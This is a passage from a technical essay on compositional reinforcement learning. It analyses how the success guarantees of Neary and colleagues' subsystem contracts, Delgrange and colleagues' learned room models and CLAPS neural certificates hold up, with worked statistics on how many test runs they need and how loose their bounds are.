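The labyrinth experiment shows both. The agent has to travel from the top left corner to the bottom left through rooms, some of which contain lava. There are 12 subsystems and 1,600 low-level states, and each action has a 10% chance of producing the result of a different action. The shortest route uses four subsystems and passes the lava. After 600,000 training steps, two of them had contracts of 1.0 and two had contracts of 0.97. (The unrounded figure must be about 0.975, since 0.97 × 0.97 is only 0.94, below the required 0.95.) One of the subsystems with a 0.97 contract, which had to cross the upper lava room, reached its limit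 of 500,000 training steps with a measured success rate of 0.88. No route through that room could then reach 0.95, even if its other subsystems never failed. The program switched to a route of five subsystems around the lava, with contracts of 0.99 each, and trained those until the route's predicted success rate passed 0.95.

Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. In some runs the policy for the lava room learned to cross it about 80% of the time, and in others it never learned to cross. The agent still met the task requirement by 1.4 million training steps in every run. A single network trained on the whole task needed about 30 million. In a version with a rolling ball and simulated physics, the agent with subsystems needed 450,000 steps, and the single network still failed after 13 million. Neary and colleagues concede that these comparisons are unfair, because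 the single network did not receive the entry and exit sets.

When the agent saw only images of its surroundings, the lava policy reached 0.94 and the predicted success of the short route was 0.91. That prediction was four percentage points too low, so the program again changed route. An agent that ranked plans by length alone would have kept the short route.

### How many trials a long plan needs

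Longer plans require much more reliable subsystems. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For the whole plan to succeed with probability 0.95, each step must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.9949, which allows about one failure in 195 attempts.

Showing by experiment that a policy is that reliable takes many runs. A policy with a true success rate below 0.9949 has a probability of less than 0.9949^N of completing N independent runs without a failure. This bound falls below 5% at N = 585, so 585 runs without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. Making the claim for all ten steps jointly again requires 99.5% confidence in each, which raises the number to 1,033 runs per step.

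An engineer who cares only about one plan needs much less testing. Michalowicz (1984), in *Calculation of Lower Confidence Bounds on System Reliability*, gives a rule for weapon fuzes whose parts must all work. The rule treats the chain as a single component that has had as many tests as its least-tested part. When no part has failed, the rule is justified because the probability that every part passes N tests is R^N, where R is the chain's true reliability, the product of the parts' reliabilities. For R below 0.95, this is under 5% at N = 59. Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, proved that the underlying method is conservative when some tests fail, under conditions that the usual ways of ranking test results meet.

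| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| One step succeeds with probability 0.9949 | 585 |
| Each of ten steps does | 1,033 per step, 10,330 in total |
| The ten-step plan succeeds with probability 0.95, from separate tests of its steps | 59 per step, 590 in total |
| The same, from tests of the whole plan | 59 complete runs |

Contracts don't reduce the testing needed for a single plan, since 590 runs of one step take about as long as 59 runs of ten steps. Complete runs also have the advantage of starting each subsystem where the previous one actually stopped. *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests* (Maranzano and Spall, 2022) describes how to combine both kinds of test in one estimate.

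The larger number of runs lets an engineer rearrange the steps. After 1,033 clean runs of each subsystem, any ten-step plan made from them has a lower bound of 0.95 on its probability of success, even if it uses the same subsystem several times. After 59 clean runs of each, the engineer knows only that each subsystem succeeds with probability at least 0.95, so if a new plan used one of them three times, the bound for those three steps alone would be 0.86.

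To be likely to pass, a policy also has to be more reliable than its contract requires. A policy with a true success rate of 0.9949 would get through 585 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy would have to fail no more than about once in 5,500 attempts.

The labyrinth tests were far smaller. If each of the five subsystems on the safe route failed in 3 of its 300 runs, the measured rates would be 0.99, their product would be 0.951, and training would stop. At 95% confidence, Michalowicz's rule would support only a product between 0.92 and 0.93. Stopping at the first measurement above the threshold also makes an overestimate more likely. However, Neary and colleagues compared the predictions with the success rate of complete runs throughout training, and the two curves agree closely.

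### The average entry state and the worst one

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that a subsystem has a single success rate. Michalowicz explicitly assumes that each test of a fuze part has the same probability of failure. But a learned policy's success rate depends on the state it starts from, and Theorem 1 requires the contract to hold from the worst state in the entry set. The 300 test runs start from entry states drawn uniformly at random, so they estimate the average success rate, which can be higher than the rate from the worst state.

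A policy's average success rate over an entry set can be much higher than its success rate from the worst state. Suppose an entry set has 100 states, and the policy always succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the last. Tests that sample the states uniformly will show a success rate of about 0.99, which seems to satisfy a contract of 0.99. But the largest p for which the theorem's condition holds is 0, and if the previous subsystem always stops in the bad state, the plan always fails.

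Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give "only rough estimates" of the lower bound, particularly for the rolling ball, which can enter a subsystem at infinitely many positions and velocities. They argue that the estimates are good enough for high-level decisions, and the experiments support this, since the program trained the right subsystems and abandoned the right route. But a guarantee requires the bound itself. In the earlier version, they suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. When applied to runs from mixed entry states, it also bounds only the average success rate across those states, and it is loose for rates near 1. Even with no failures, it would take about 57,000 runs to show a rate of 0.9949, compared with 585 by the direct calculation.

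If the entry sets are finite, an engineer can test each state separately. Ten subsystems with ten entry states each require 100 claims, and establishing them all together with 95% confidence takes 1,482 failure-free runs per state, or 148,200 in total. A simulator can do this quickly, but a physical robot would take 103 days at one minute per run. If the entry sets are infinite, no number of runs is enough without a further assumption, such as that success rates change only gradually between neighbouring states.

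A weaker assumption is often easier to defend. If no entry state is more than r times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most r times the average failure rate in the tests. With r = 5 and a tested failure rate of 0.5%, the subsystem fails in at most 2.5% of uses. In the example with one bad state, r is 100 and the limit is 100%, which is correct.

The difference between average and worst matters most when subsystems move to a new task, because each then follows a different predecessor. Neary and colleagues tested this with the rolling ball in four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. Each policy observed the ball's position relative to its own entry point, so a room looked the same anywhere in the labyrinth. Training three subsystems for the first labyrinth took 150,000 steps. For the second, the program reused two of them and trained a new one, and the measured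 success rate of complete runs matched the prediction. For the fourth, it built a plan entirely from existing subsystems and, before the agent had taken a step there, predicted that the plan would meet the 0.95 requirement.

This is an advantage over a single network, which would need new tests for every labyrinth. The matching result in the second labyrinth suggests that the new order of rooms did not send the ball into bad entry states. The entry sets included only positions within half a metre of a given point and speeds up to half a metre per second. Their small size limited how much success could vary. With larger entry sets, an average measured in one labyrinth could be misleading in the next.

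The rooms also stayed the same. If a floor became slippery, even a contract proved for every entry state might no longer hold. When the dynamics change in a known set of states, *VeRecycle* (2025) recomputes each subsystem's guaranteed probability of success and searches for the best route again. Since the probabilities along a route multiply, the search can give each step a weight of −log p, so that the route with the lowest total weight has the highest guaranteed probability of success. The plan's optimality therefore matters during execution, unlike that of the lowest-cost plans in Baheri and Alm's agent.

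### Training and testing for bad entry states

A policy trained only to finish its own subtask may stop in a state that is a poor starting point for the next one. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, observed this with a simulated racing car that had one policy for each type of track segment. The car sometimes finished a segment close to a wall and facing it, which made the next segment hard to complete.

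Jothimurugan and colleagues treat the choice of the next subtask as a move by an opponent. When a policy finishes in state s, its training signal includes the value of continuing from s with whichever next subtask has the lowest value. The policy for a left turn therefore learns to end the turn in a position from which the car can drive any segment that may follow. For environments with finitely many states and actions, they prove that a version of the method converges to the best policies for this game.

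The tests used sequences of up to five rooms and up to 25 track segments, including some that a search program had chosen to make the policies fail. The method clearly outperformed policies trained separately for their own subtasks, which could not complete long sequences. It also outperformed policies trained separately, starting from the states where earlier segments ended, which indicates that practising from awkward states is not enough and that the preceding policy has to avoid them.

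However, the opponent chooses only the order of subtasks, and chance still determines the resulting states. An exit state that occurs once in 10,000 runs has almost no effect on training, even if every policy that could run next fails from it. The method improves the average entry state but does not bound the worst one.

Another approach is to change the contract. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a program that compares the starting states of successful and failed runs, fits a flat boundary between them, and keeps only the successful side as the entry set. In one test, where the goal was unreachable from part of the starting region, this raised the success rate from 40% to 80%. Some gain would appear even with an unchanged policy, because the new test leaves out the states where it failed. The previous subsystem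 now has to reach a smaller exit set, which shifts part of the difficulty to that subsystem.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the revised task description also satisfies the original. The proof concerds only the descriptions, so they measure separately how often the policies satisfy them. They run each subtask 1,000 times and multiply the success rates along the best route. In randomly generated labyrinths of 100 rooms, their revisions raised this product from about 20% to about 60%, short of the 99% target. With a different learning algorithm, some subtasks never succeeded during exploration, so the program had no successful runs from which to compute a revision.

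Sampling can also provide information about the worst case if the engineer accepts that a small share of cases is exempt. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies this idea to environments with unknown parameters.

The guarantee combines the worst result among the sampled environments with a bound on the probability that an unseen environment is worse. The same reasoning works for entry states. If an engineer draws 59 entry states at random and establishes a success rate of at least 0.99 from each, then with 95% confidence the policy has that success rate from at least 95% of entry states, weighted by their sampling probability. The remaining 5% could still include a state from which the policy always fails.

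With a finite model of the whole system, a program can compute the worst case directly. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) write the probability of an error as x · b, where x lists the probability of starting in each state and b lists the probability of an error from each. The designer states what is known about x, and a linear program, a standard optimization method, finds the worst x that fits. In the example with one bad state out of 100, knowing that no entry state has a probability above 5% limits the failure rate to 5%. The designer can also start from a tolerable error probability and derive the entry condition. If the limit is 1%, the least restrictive condition that ensures it is x · b ≤ 0.01. In the example, this means the previous subsystem may stop in the bad state at most 1% of the time.

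Such a condition on probabilities is less demanding than a contract for every entry state, but it depends on the numbers in b. Watson and colleagues use recorded images to estimate how often a neural network misreads its camera, separately for each type of condition. A network that guides aircraft on taxiways estimated the heading with 91.25% accuracy in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones, so a model built from bright images alone would badly underestimate errors at dusk. Other methods prove a policy's success over a whole region of states without trials, although *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that their bounds may be too coarse to show whether a property holds.

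### Knowing when a subtask has finished

Every contract also relies on the agent stopping when it reaches the exit set. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism ensures this. An agent that observes its full state can check directly, but one that sees only images may not be able to tell one doorway from another. In the image experiments, the policies chose actions from camera views, but the signal that a subtask had finished was assumed to be correct. Jothimurugan and colleagues make the same assumption for the racing car, and mention that earlier researchers trained a separate network to detect the end of a segment.

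A signal that comes too early starts the next policy outside its entry set, where its contract does not apply. If the signal is missed, the current policy keeps running until time runs out and may leave the exit set again. If ten subsystems each reach their exit sets with probability 0.9949, and the signal correctly reports this 99% of the time, the overall success rate falls from 0.95 to about 0.86.

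The designer can make the contract cover the signal by counting a run as successful only if the agent stops inside the exit set on its own signal. Theorem 1 then holds without a separate assumption about stopping. The tests need an independent record of where the agent was. A simulator provides this automatically, but a physical robot needs extra sensors to obtain it.

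## Planning over learned models of rooms

A contract reduces each subsystem to a single success rate, which has to hold from every state in the entry set. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, keep more information by also learning a small model of each sub-goal policy's surroundings. A planner can use the model to compute how well the policy will do from a particular entrance. The guarantee limits how far these computed values can be from the true ones.

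### The map and the rooms

The running example is a robot that delivers a package in a warehouse, among forklifts, workers and other robots. The designer supplies a map, a graph with one node for each room and an edge wherever two rooms connect. For every room and exit, reinforcement learning trains a policy to leave through that exit without entering a forbidden state, such as a collision. The program needs only a simulator of each room, so nobody has to describe how the forklifts move. (CLAPS, the method in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, attaches a mathematical certificate to each policy but requires known dynamics.) The user states the overall task on the map, for instance "reach the loading bay".

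Whenever the agent enters a room, the planner chooses an exit and runs the policy for it. The best exit can depend on the door the agent has just used. Suppose the policy for the right-hand exit is safe from the bottom door but hits an obstacle when it starts at the left door. A planner that bases its choice only on the current room cannot choose well in both cases. Neary and colleagues avoid this problem through their contracts. Delgrange and colleagues have the planner store the previous room, and prove that a longer memory would not improve its choices for a given set of policies.

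The planner's model therefore needs one state for each way of entering a room, and one for failure. A three-by-three map with a door between every two neighbouring rooms has 12 doors. Each door leads both ways, so there are 24 ways of entering a room and the model has 25 states, however large the rooms are.

The model discounts success by time, so a run scores γᵗ if it reaches the goal after t steps without entering a forbidden state, and 0 otherwise. A controller's value is its average score, which approaches the probability of success as γ approaches 1. If the agent crosses two rooms in three steps each, its score is γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶, so the planner can multiply the room values along a route. Theorem 4 in the paper proves that if the room values are correct, a plan has the same value in this small model as in the full environment.

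The multiplication assumes that when the agent enters a room, the probabilities of its possible entry states may depend on the door but not on how the agent left the previous room. This is close to Konidaris and colleagues' subgoal condition. The assumption can fail in a warehouse, because a robot that leaves one room with a forklift close behind is in more danger in the next room than the average robot using that door.

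### Measuring the error of a learned model

The learned model of a room is an MDP with finitely many states, called latent states. A neural network φ maps each low-level state to a latent state, which is a string of bits rather than a set of named facts. Delgrange and colleagues assume that φ preserves which states are exits and which are forbidden. The policy receives only the latent state, so the same policy can run in the room and in the model. Their training procedure alternates between improving the policy and the model, whereas earlier methods trained a policy and then compressed it into a simpler one.

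The transition loss L measures the model's error:

L = average of D(true next latent state, predicted next latent state).

D is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It ranges from 0 to 1. The average covers the states and actions that occur in the long run under the policy. The loss limits the average difference between a state's true value and its value in the model:

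average |true value − model value| ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

Roughly, the model can be off by L at each step, and these errors add up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With L = 0.01, the limit rises from 0.09 at γ = 0.9 to 0.99 at γ = 0.99.

This is an average over all the states the policy visits, while a user cares about the value at the start of a run. The start occurs only once per run, so the average can hide a large error there. Theorem 1 in the paper therefore bounds the error at the start by

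L × (average run length) / (1 − γ).

Nobody can compute L directly, because the true transition probabilities are unknown. Instead, the program runs the policy and, after each step, records the probability that the model assigned to the next latent state. The estimate L̂ is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independently drawn transitions give 95% confidence that L is below L̂ + 0.01.

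The limit on the value gap is also loose because L̂ estimates an upper bound on L, and that bound can be large even when L is zero. More samples cannot remove this looseness. In the two-room grid with a locked door, a move takes effect with probability 0.9. A perfect model assigns probability 0.9 to the outcome that occurs 90% of the time and 0.1 to the other. The average probability it assigns to the observed outcome is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so L̂ is about 0.18 even though the model has no error. At γ = 0.99, the resulting limit on the value gap is about 18, but the gap can't exceed 1.

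The long version of the paper, which first appeared as *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), explains why the program uses the upper bound. Estimating L itself would require the true distribution of next states at each sampled point, but a run provides only one next state. A simulator that can return to the same state many times could provide more, but this would take many more steps.

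### Entering a room from a different distribution

The agent trains in each room separately, before a planner exists. The designer must choose where the agent starts, and in the experiments it starts at each possible entry position with equal probability. Once the planner has picked a route, the agent may use only one or two of a room's doors. The policy then visits different states than in training, so L, an average over visited states, may no longer describe the model's accuracy.

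Suppose a model of a 20-by-20 room is right everywhere except in four cells by the top door, where it is completely wrong. If training visits all 400 cells equally often, the loss L is 0.01. If the planner's route always enters by the top door and crosses the room in 20 steps, four of them in those cells, the loss along the route is 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the limit on the value gap rises from about 1 to about 20, even though the policy and the model are the same.

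Theorem 5 in the paper carries the room guarantees over to the whole controller in spite of this shift. It requires state coverage, which means that every state the agent keeps visiting in a room under the planner must also be one it keeps visiting in training. The designer has to ensure this through the choice of starting states. The theorem also adds a second error term, the entrance loss L_I. This is the total variation distance between the true distribution of latent states at a door and a learned one, averaged over the doors the agent uses. The bound is then

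|true value − planner's value| ≤ (L_I + K × average room loss) × (average run length) / (1 − γ).

The room losses here come from training, and the constant K accounts for the change in starting states. The planner can therefore reuse the policies and models for a new map or task without retraining them, as long as the coverage assumption still holds.

K may be enormous. When training and use have the same possible entry states, Delgrange and colleagues' proof uses the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in the two settings, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 2 and only 100 states, this factor is about 10³⁰.

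A more direct argument gives a much smaller factor. Suppose no entry state's probability changes by more than a factor of r in either direction. Then, during one crossing of the room, the expected number of visits to any state grows by at most a factor of r, and the average length of a crossing shrinks by at most the same factor. The share of time the agent spends in any state therefore grows by at most r², which is 4 when r = 2. The bound r must still hold for the complete entry state, including where the forklifts are when the robot comes in.

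For the entrance loss, Delgrange and colleagues run the agent through the map with randomly chosen room policies, record its entry states, and train another network on 25,600 of them. Data from random routes suit any planner if the assumption about doors holds. Otherwise, the planner's own route may bring the agent to the same door in different states, and the learned entrance distribution will be wrong for that route. The published results include no estimate of the entrance loss or of K.

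### The two case studies

The first case study is a grid of nine rooms, each 20 by 20 cells. Eleven adversaries move between the rooms, some following the walls, some moving at random and some chasing the agent. The agent loses one of its lives when an adversary touches it or time runs out. Delgrange and colleagues trained four policies, one for each direction, and used them in every room. A single deep Q-network, trained on the whole task with extra rewards for approaching the goal, learned to avoid adversaries better but struggled to reach the goal.

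The second case study uses an eight-room environment in the video game Doom. The agent receives a single game image along with its velocity, angle and health. Enemies pursue and attack it, and more appear during the run. As in the first case study, there are four policies.

The published losses and the limits they imply for the average value gap at γ = 0.99 are as follows:

| Exit direction | Loss L̂, grid | Limit, grid | Loss L̂, Doom | Limit, Doom |
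|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.504 | 50 | 0.320 | 32 |
| Left | 0.778 | 77 | 0.449 | 44 |
| Up | 0.496 | 49 | 0.379 | 38 |
| Down | 0.481 | 48 | 0.481 | 48 |

All eight limits are vacuous because two values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. Even the tightest limit is too loose by a factor of 32. A limit of 0.1 would need a loss of about 0.001, so the model would have to give an average probability of 0.999 to whatever happens next. When adversaries move at random, even a perfect model could do that only if φ hid nearly all of their movement.

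These figures are also the favourable ones, because they apply to the average over visited states. For the value at the start of a run, when runs average 50 steps, the best loss gives a limit of 1,600. The limit for the whole controller would be even higher, because a run through several rooms takes longer and the limit also includes the entrance loss and K.

Delgrange and colleagues then had the planner compute a controller for each environment and compared the controller's predicted value with its value in test runs. To test whether the policies could be reused, they also enlarged the grid to 25 and 49 rooms and added enemies in Doom, without retraining the policies or the room models.

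| Environment | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 enemies at the start | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 enemies | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
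| Doom, 20 enemies | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

All three Doom predictions are within the margins of error of the observed values, and they fall as the number of enemies rises. The room models stayed the same, so the predictions presumably fell because the agent met more enemies on entering a room, which the entrance distribution records.

In the grid, every prediction is too high. With nine rooms and one life, the prediction is nearly twice the observed value. With three lives, it is more than 40 times the observed value, and with 49 rooms, about 760 times.

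The model badly underestimated how long the agent would take to reach the goal, though it may have been roughly right about how often the agent would succeed. With nine rooms and three lives, the agent reached the goal in 70% of runs, so an average score of 0.010 means that the successful runs averaged more than 400 steps. The predicted score of 0.434 corresponds to reaching the goal every time in about 83 steps.

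The number of lives is one possible cause. The room policies trained with a single life, and an agent's remaining lives carry over from room to room, which the assumption about doors does not allow for. An agent with several lives can also survive a timeout, which lengthens the run. But this can't be the whole explanation, because with the same route and behaviour, extra lives could only have added successful runs, and the observed value could not have fallen from 0.075 to 0.010. Either the planner chose a different route, or the policies, which can observe the number of lives, acted differently.

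The planner may also have made the error worse, because it selects the plan with the highest predicted value and so favours plans that the model overestimates. If every plan's predicted value were within 0.1 of its true value, the chosen plan would be at most 0.2 worse than the best plan available with the same policies. In one setting the error was 0.42, so a plan's being optimal in the model gives little assurance that it was a good choice in the grid.

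### What a true but vacuous bound is worth

Delgrange and colleagues consider the grid predictions consistent with the observations because the predictions lie between the observed value and the success rate. For Doom, they note that the losses are lower, which in theory indicates a more accurate model, and that the predictions are indeed closer to the observations.

The first comparison is a weak test. The predictions use γ = 0.99, so they should match the observed value at the same γ rather than the success rate. The interval between that value and the success rate also widens as runs get longer. With nine rooms and three lives, any prediction from 0.010 to 0.70 would have counted as consistent.

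The second comparison provides some evidence, but the losses in the two environments overlap, and L̂ reflects both the model's errors and the environment's randomness. A lower L̂ in Doom could mean that the model is better or that the next latent state is easier to predict. Within one environment and for a given φ, the randomness is the same for every model, so L̂ is a sensible score for choosing between models and a sensible loss to minimize in training.

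The theorem also shows that the planner's predictions become correct if the room losses and the entrance loss go to zero while K and the run length stay bounded. Its conditions include coverage of the entry states, which an engineer might otherwise overlook. But it gives a user no assurance about a particular controller, since a bound of 32 would allow a predicted value of 0.9 when the true value is 0. The evidence that the Doom controller works comes from the test runs.

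Direct testing again takes less work, since 185 independent complete runs are enough to determine a controller's success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But a tight version of Theorem 5 would let an engineer calculate the value for a new building before the robot enters it. The grid results show that the method is still far from this. The policies transferred fairly well to 25 rooms, succeeding about half the time, but the predictions for those maps were too high by factors of about 20 and 40.

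Better algebra alone doesn't solve the problem. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study the general question of how far a value can be off when the model's transition probabilities are wrong. They observe that the usual proof adds a fresh error at every step, until the model has misplaced more than all of the probability there is. They instead track how much probability the true and the predicted distributions still share after t steps, which is at least (1 − L)ᵗ if the error in every state is at most L. For a value between 0 and 1 and a model that is right about rewards, their bound becomes

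γL / (1 − γ + γL).

This never exceeds 1, but at γ = 0.99 and L = 0.32 it is 0.97, which still rules out almost nothing. A gap of 0.1 would require a loss of about 0.0011 instead of 0.0010. The bound also requires the error to be small in every state, so it does not apply directly to an average loss such as the one in the case studies.

Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound exists under their assumptions by constructing a case that reaches it. In the true environment, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever. The model wrongly adds a probability L, at every step, of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. With L = 0.32, the true value is 1 and the model's value is about 0.03. Predictions from a model with that loss can therefore be nearly useless, even though the Doom predictions happened to be accurate. A tighter guarantee requires knowing more than the size of the error,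 such as whether it concerns something that affects the goal.

A smaller γ would tighten all of these bounds but, as with Baheri and Alm's theorem, would discount distant goals too heavily. In Doom with eight enemies, a success rate of 0.89 gives an observed value of only 0.234 even at γ = 0.99. Raising γ to 0.999 reduces the discounting, but the same loss of 0.32 then gives a bound of about 320.

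In an earlier workshop paper, *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Delgrange and colleagues call their bounds "currently quite conservative" and leave refining them to future work. In a research agenda, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), Delgrange still describes the available estimates of model error as conservative, adds that they often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, and gives no tighter bound.

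Delgrange's main proposal on this point is to replace a single average loss with local estimates that the agent updates as it collects data. In the warehouse example, the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor, and its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe and offers a high reward. But the robot has never seen the forklifts there. A local estimate would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the planner could avoid it or send the robot to gather data. Delgrange also suggests keeping a set of models that all fit the data, and accepting a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and do not scale to large environments. Recent theorems extend the idea to deep networks, but Delgrange notes that they do not yet provide practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions.

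## Neural policies with mathematical certificates

Delgrange and colleagues' bounds are loose partly because a program has to estimate from samples how far a learned model is from the real room. If the designer can write down the dynamics, a program can use them to prove a minimum probability that a neural policy will succeed from every starting state, without relying on test runs. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAPS, a method that does this for each step of a plan. CLAPS trains a neural policy for the step together with a certificate, a second neural network whose values must satisfy conditions that imply the minimum probability.

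### Four conditions on one function

Each step is a reach-avoid task, in which the agent starts anywhere in a given region and has to reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one. The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale, a function V that assigns a number to every state. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.) Most of the same researchers had introduced it in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). For a required success probability p, V has to meet four conditions:

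1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every start state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state. For p = 0.95, this threshold is 20.
4. In every state outside the target where V is below the threshold, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

A small example has four cells in a row, with a pit at one end and the goal at the other. The agent starts next to the goal. Each step takes it one cell towards the goal with probability 0.9 and one cell towards the pit with probability 0.1. These values of V meet all four conditions, with ε = 0.1:

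| Cell | V | Expected V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | no condition |
| Start, next to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Next to the pit | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 |
| Pit | 20 | no condition |

A bad step can still raise V, since only the average has to fall.

This limits failures because V behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most 1 euro, plays a game that loses money on average, and cannot go into debt. The gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1 euro. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 euros. If the chance of getting there were more than 5%, those outcomes alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1 euro, since no debts could offset them. So V reaches 20 in at most 5% of runs. Because V is at least 20 in every unsafe state, the agent enters one before reaching the target in at most 5% of runs.

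The fixed decrease ε also prevents the agent from wandering forever. V starts at 1 or less, decreases by at least ε per step on average, and cannot fall below 0, so the expected number of steps before the agent reaches the target or V reaches the threshold is at most 1/ε, or 10 in the example. The agent therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.95.

The true probability in the example is about 98.9%. A better choice of V, with a value just under 91 for the pit and just under 10 for the cell beside it, proves almost exactly this figure, so the conditions themselves allow a nearly tight bound here. In larger problems, the difficulty is finding a good V and checking it.

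### Checking infinitely many states

A program can check four cells one by one, but it can't check every position of a robot that moves continuously. CLAPS lays a grid over the state space and uses Lipschitz constants to bound how much a function can change between grid points. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d.

Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes V by at most L_V τ. It changes the policy's action by at most L_π τ, and the next state by at most L_f (1 + L_π) τ, where L_f is the constant for the dynamics. Adding up the effects on V before and after the step gives a total of τK, with

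K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

Condition 4 therefore holds in every state if, at each relevant grid point,

expected next V < V − τK.

With L_V = 5, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, K is 20, so on a grid with τ = 0.001, V must fall by more than 0.02 on average at each point.

For conditions 2 and 3, the program computes limits on V over the whole of each grid cell that overlaps the start region or the unsafe region, by passing ranges of numbers through the network layer by layer instead of single numbers. It handles noise similarly, dividing the possible disturbances into intervals and weighting the highest V on each interval by the interval's probability. Condition 1 holds automatically because the network's last layer can't produce a negative number.

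Training and checking alternate:

1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains an initial policy.
2. The program trains V and adjusts the policy to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of states.
3. It checks the conditions over the whole space, and stops if they all hold.
4. Otherwise it adds the states where a check failed to the training set, makes the grid finer, and returns to training, until time runs out.

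Training changes the policy too, so a failed check can lead to safer behaviour as well as a better proof. Training also penalizes large Lipschitz constants, since smaller ones allow a coarser grid. The guarantee depends only on the final check, not on how well the training procedure works in general. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", though the policy may still be good.

### From one step to a whole plan

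The user states the task in SPECTRL, a language for combining goals and safety requirements in sequence or as alternatives. A program turns the task into an acyclic graph whose nodes are regions of states and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks. Each policy must work from every state in its start region and finish inside the next policy's start region. This satisfies Neary and colleagues' composability condition, so the probability of completing a path is at least the product of the bounds for its edges. Their theorem requires bounds that hold from the worst entry state, which a certificate provides and their test runs do not.

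CLAPS processes each node after all the nodes that have edges leading into it. For each incoming edge, it uses binary search to find the highest success probability for which it can train and certify a policy. It multiplies this probability by the bound for the edge's starting node, and uses the largest product as the new node's bound. If a node's bound is below the probability the user requires, CLAPS ignores the edges leading out of it, because further multiplication could not raise the bound. CLAPS therefore chooses a route by its certified probability of success, whereas Baheri and Alm's planner minimizes the cost in a symbolic model.

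If a region contains every state in which an operator's precondition holds, the certificate establishes a probabilistic version of part of what Lifschitz's theorem assumes. From each of those states, including ones nobody has sampled, the policy achieves the intended effect with at least the certified probability. The certificate doesn't ensure that other facts stay the same unless the designer marks the states where they change as unsafe.

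### The nine-room experiment

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on a three-by-three grid of rooms, each one unit wide. The agent starts near the centre of one corner room and must reach a small region in the opposite corner room without touching a wall. Each step moves it by up to about 0.1 units in each direction, plus random noise.

They first trained a single policy for the whole task. It occasionally hit a wall, and the program could not certify it for any probability. They then split the task into trips between regions at the centres of the rooms, with a limit of four hours per trip. The program certified policies for nine of these trips, with bounds between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best complete route used three of them:

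| Part of the route | Certified probability |
|---|---|
| Start room to the neighbouring room | 72.3% |
| Across two rooms | 61.5% |
| Into the goal room | 74.5% |
| Whole route | 33.0% |

Splitting a task further can weaken the guarantee. For the trip from the start to another corner room, one policy had a bound of 57.7%, while two policies in sequence had a combined bound of about 54%. The program also failed to certify any route from that corner room to the goal, so a designer who had chosen this simple decomposition by hand would have had no guarantee.

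A 33% guarantee allows two failures in every three runs. The actual success rate may be much higher, because none of the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plot touches a wall, and they say their bounds may not be tight. Test runs could support a higher figure, but only for starting states drawn the same way as in the tests, whereas the certified 33% holds from every state in the start region.

Certificates for single tasks had already reached higher probabilities. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* reports certified probabilities of up to 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding two obstacles. A simpler kind of certificate, trained without the safety condition and rescaled afterwards, gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third. But even if every step of a ten-step plan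 were certified at 93.3%, the bound for the whole plan would be only 50%.

### Higher probabilities for longer plans

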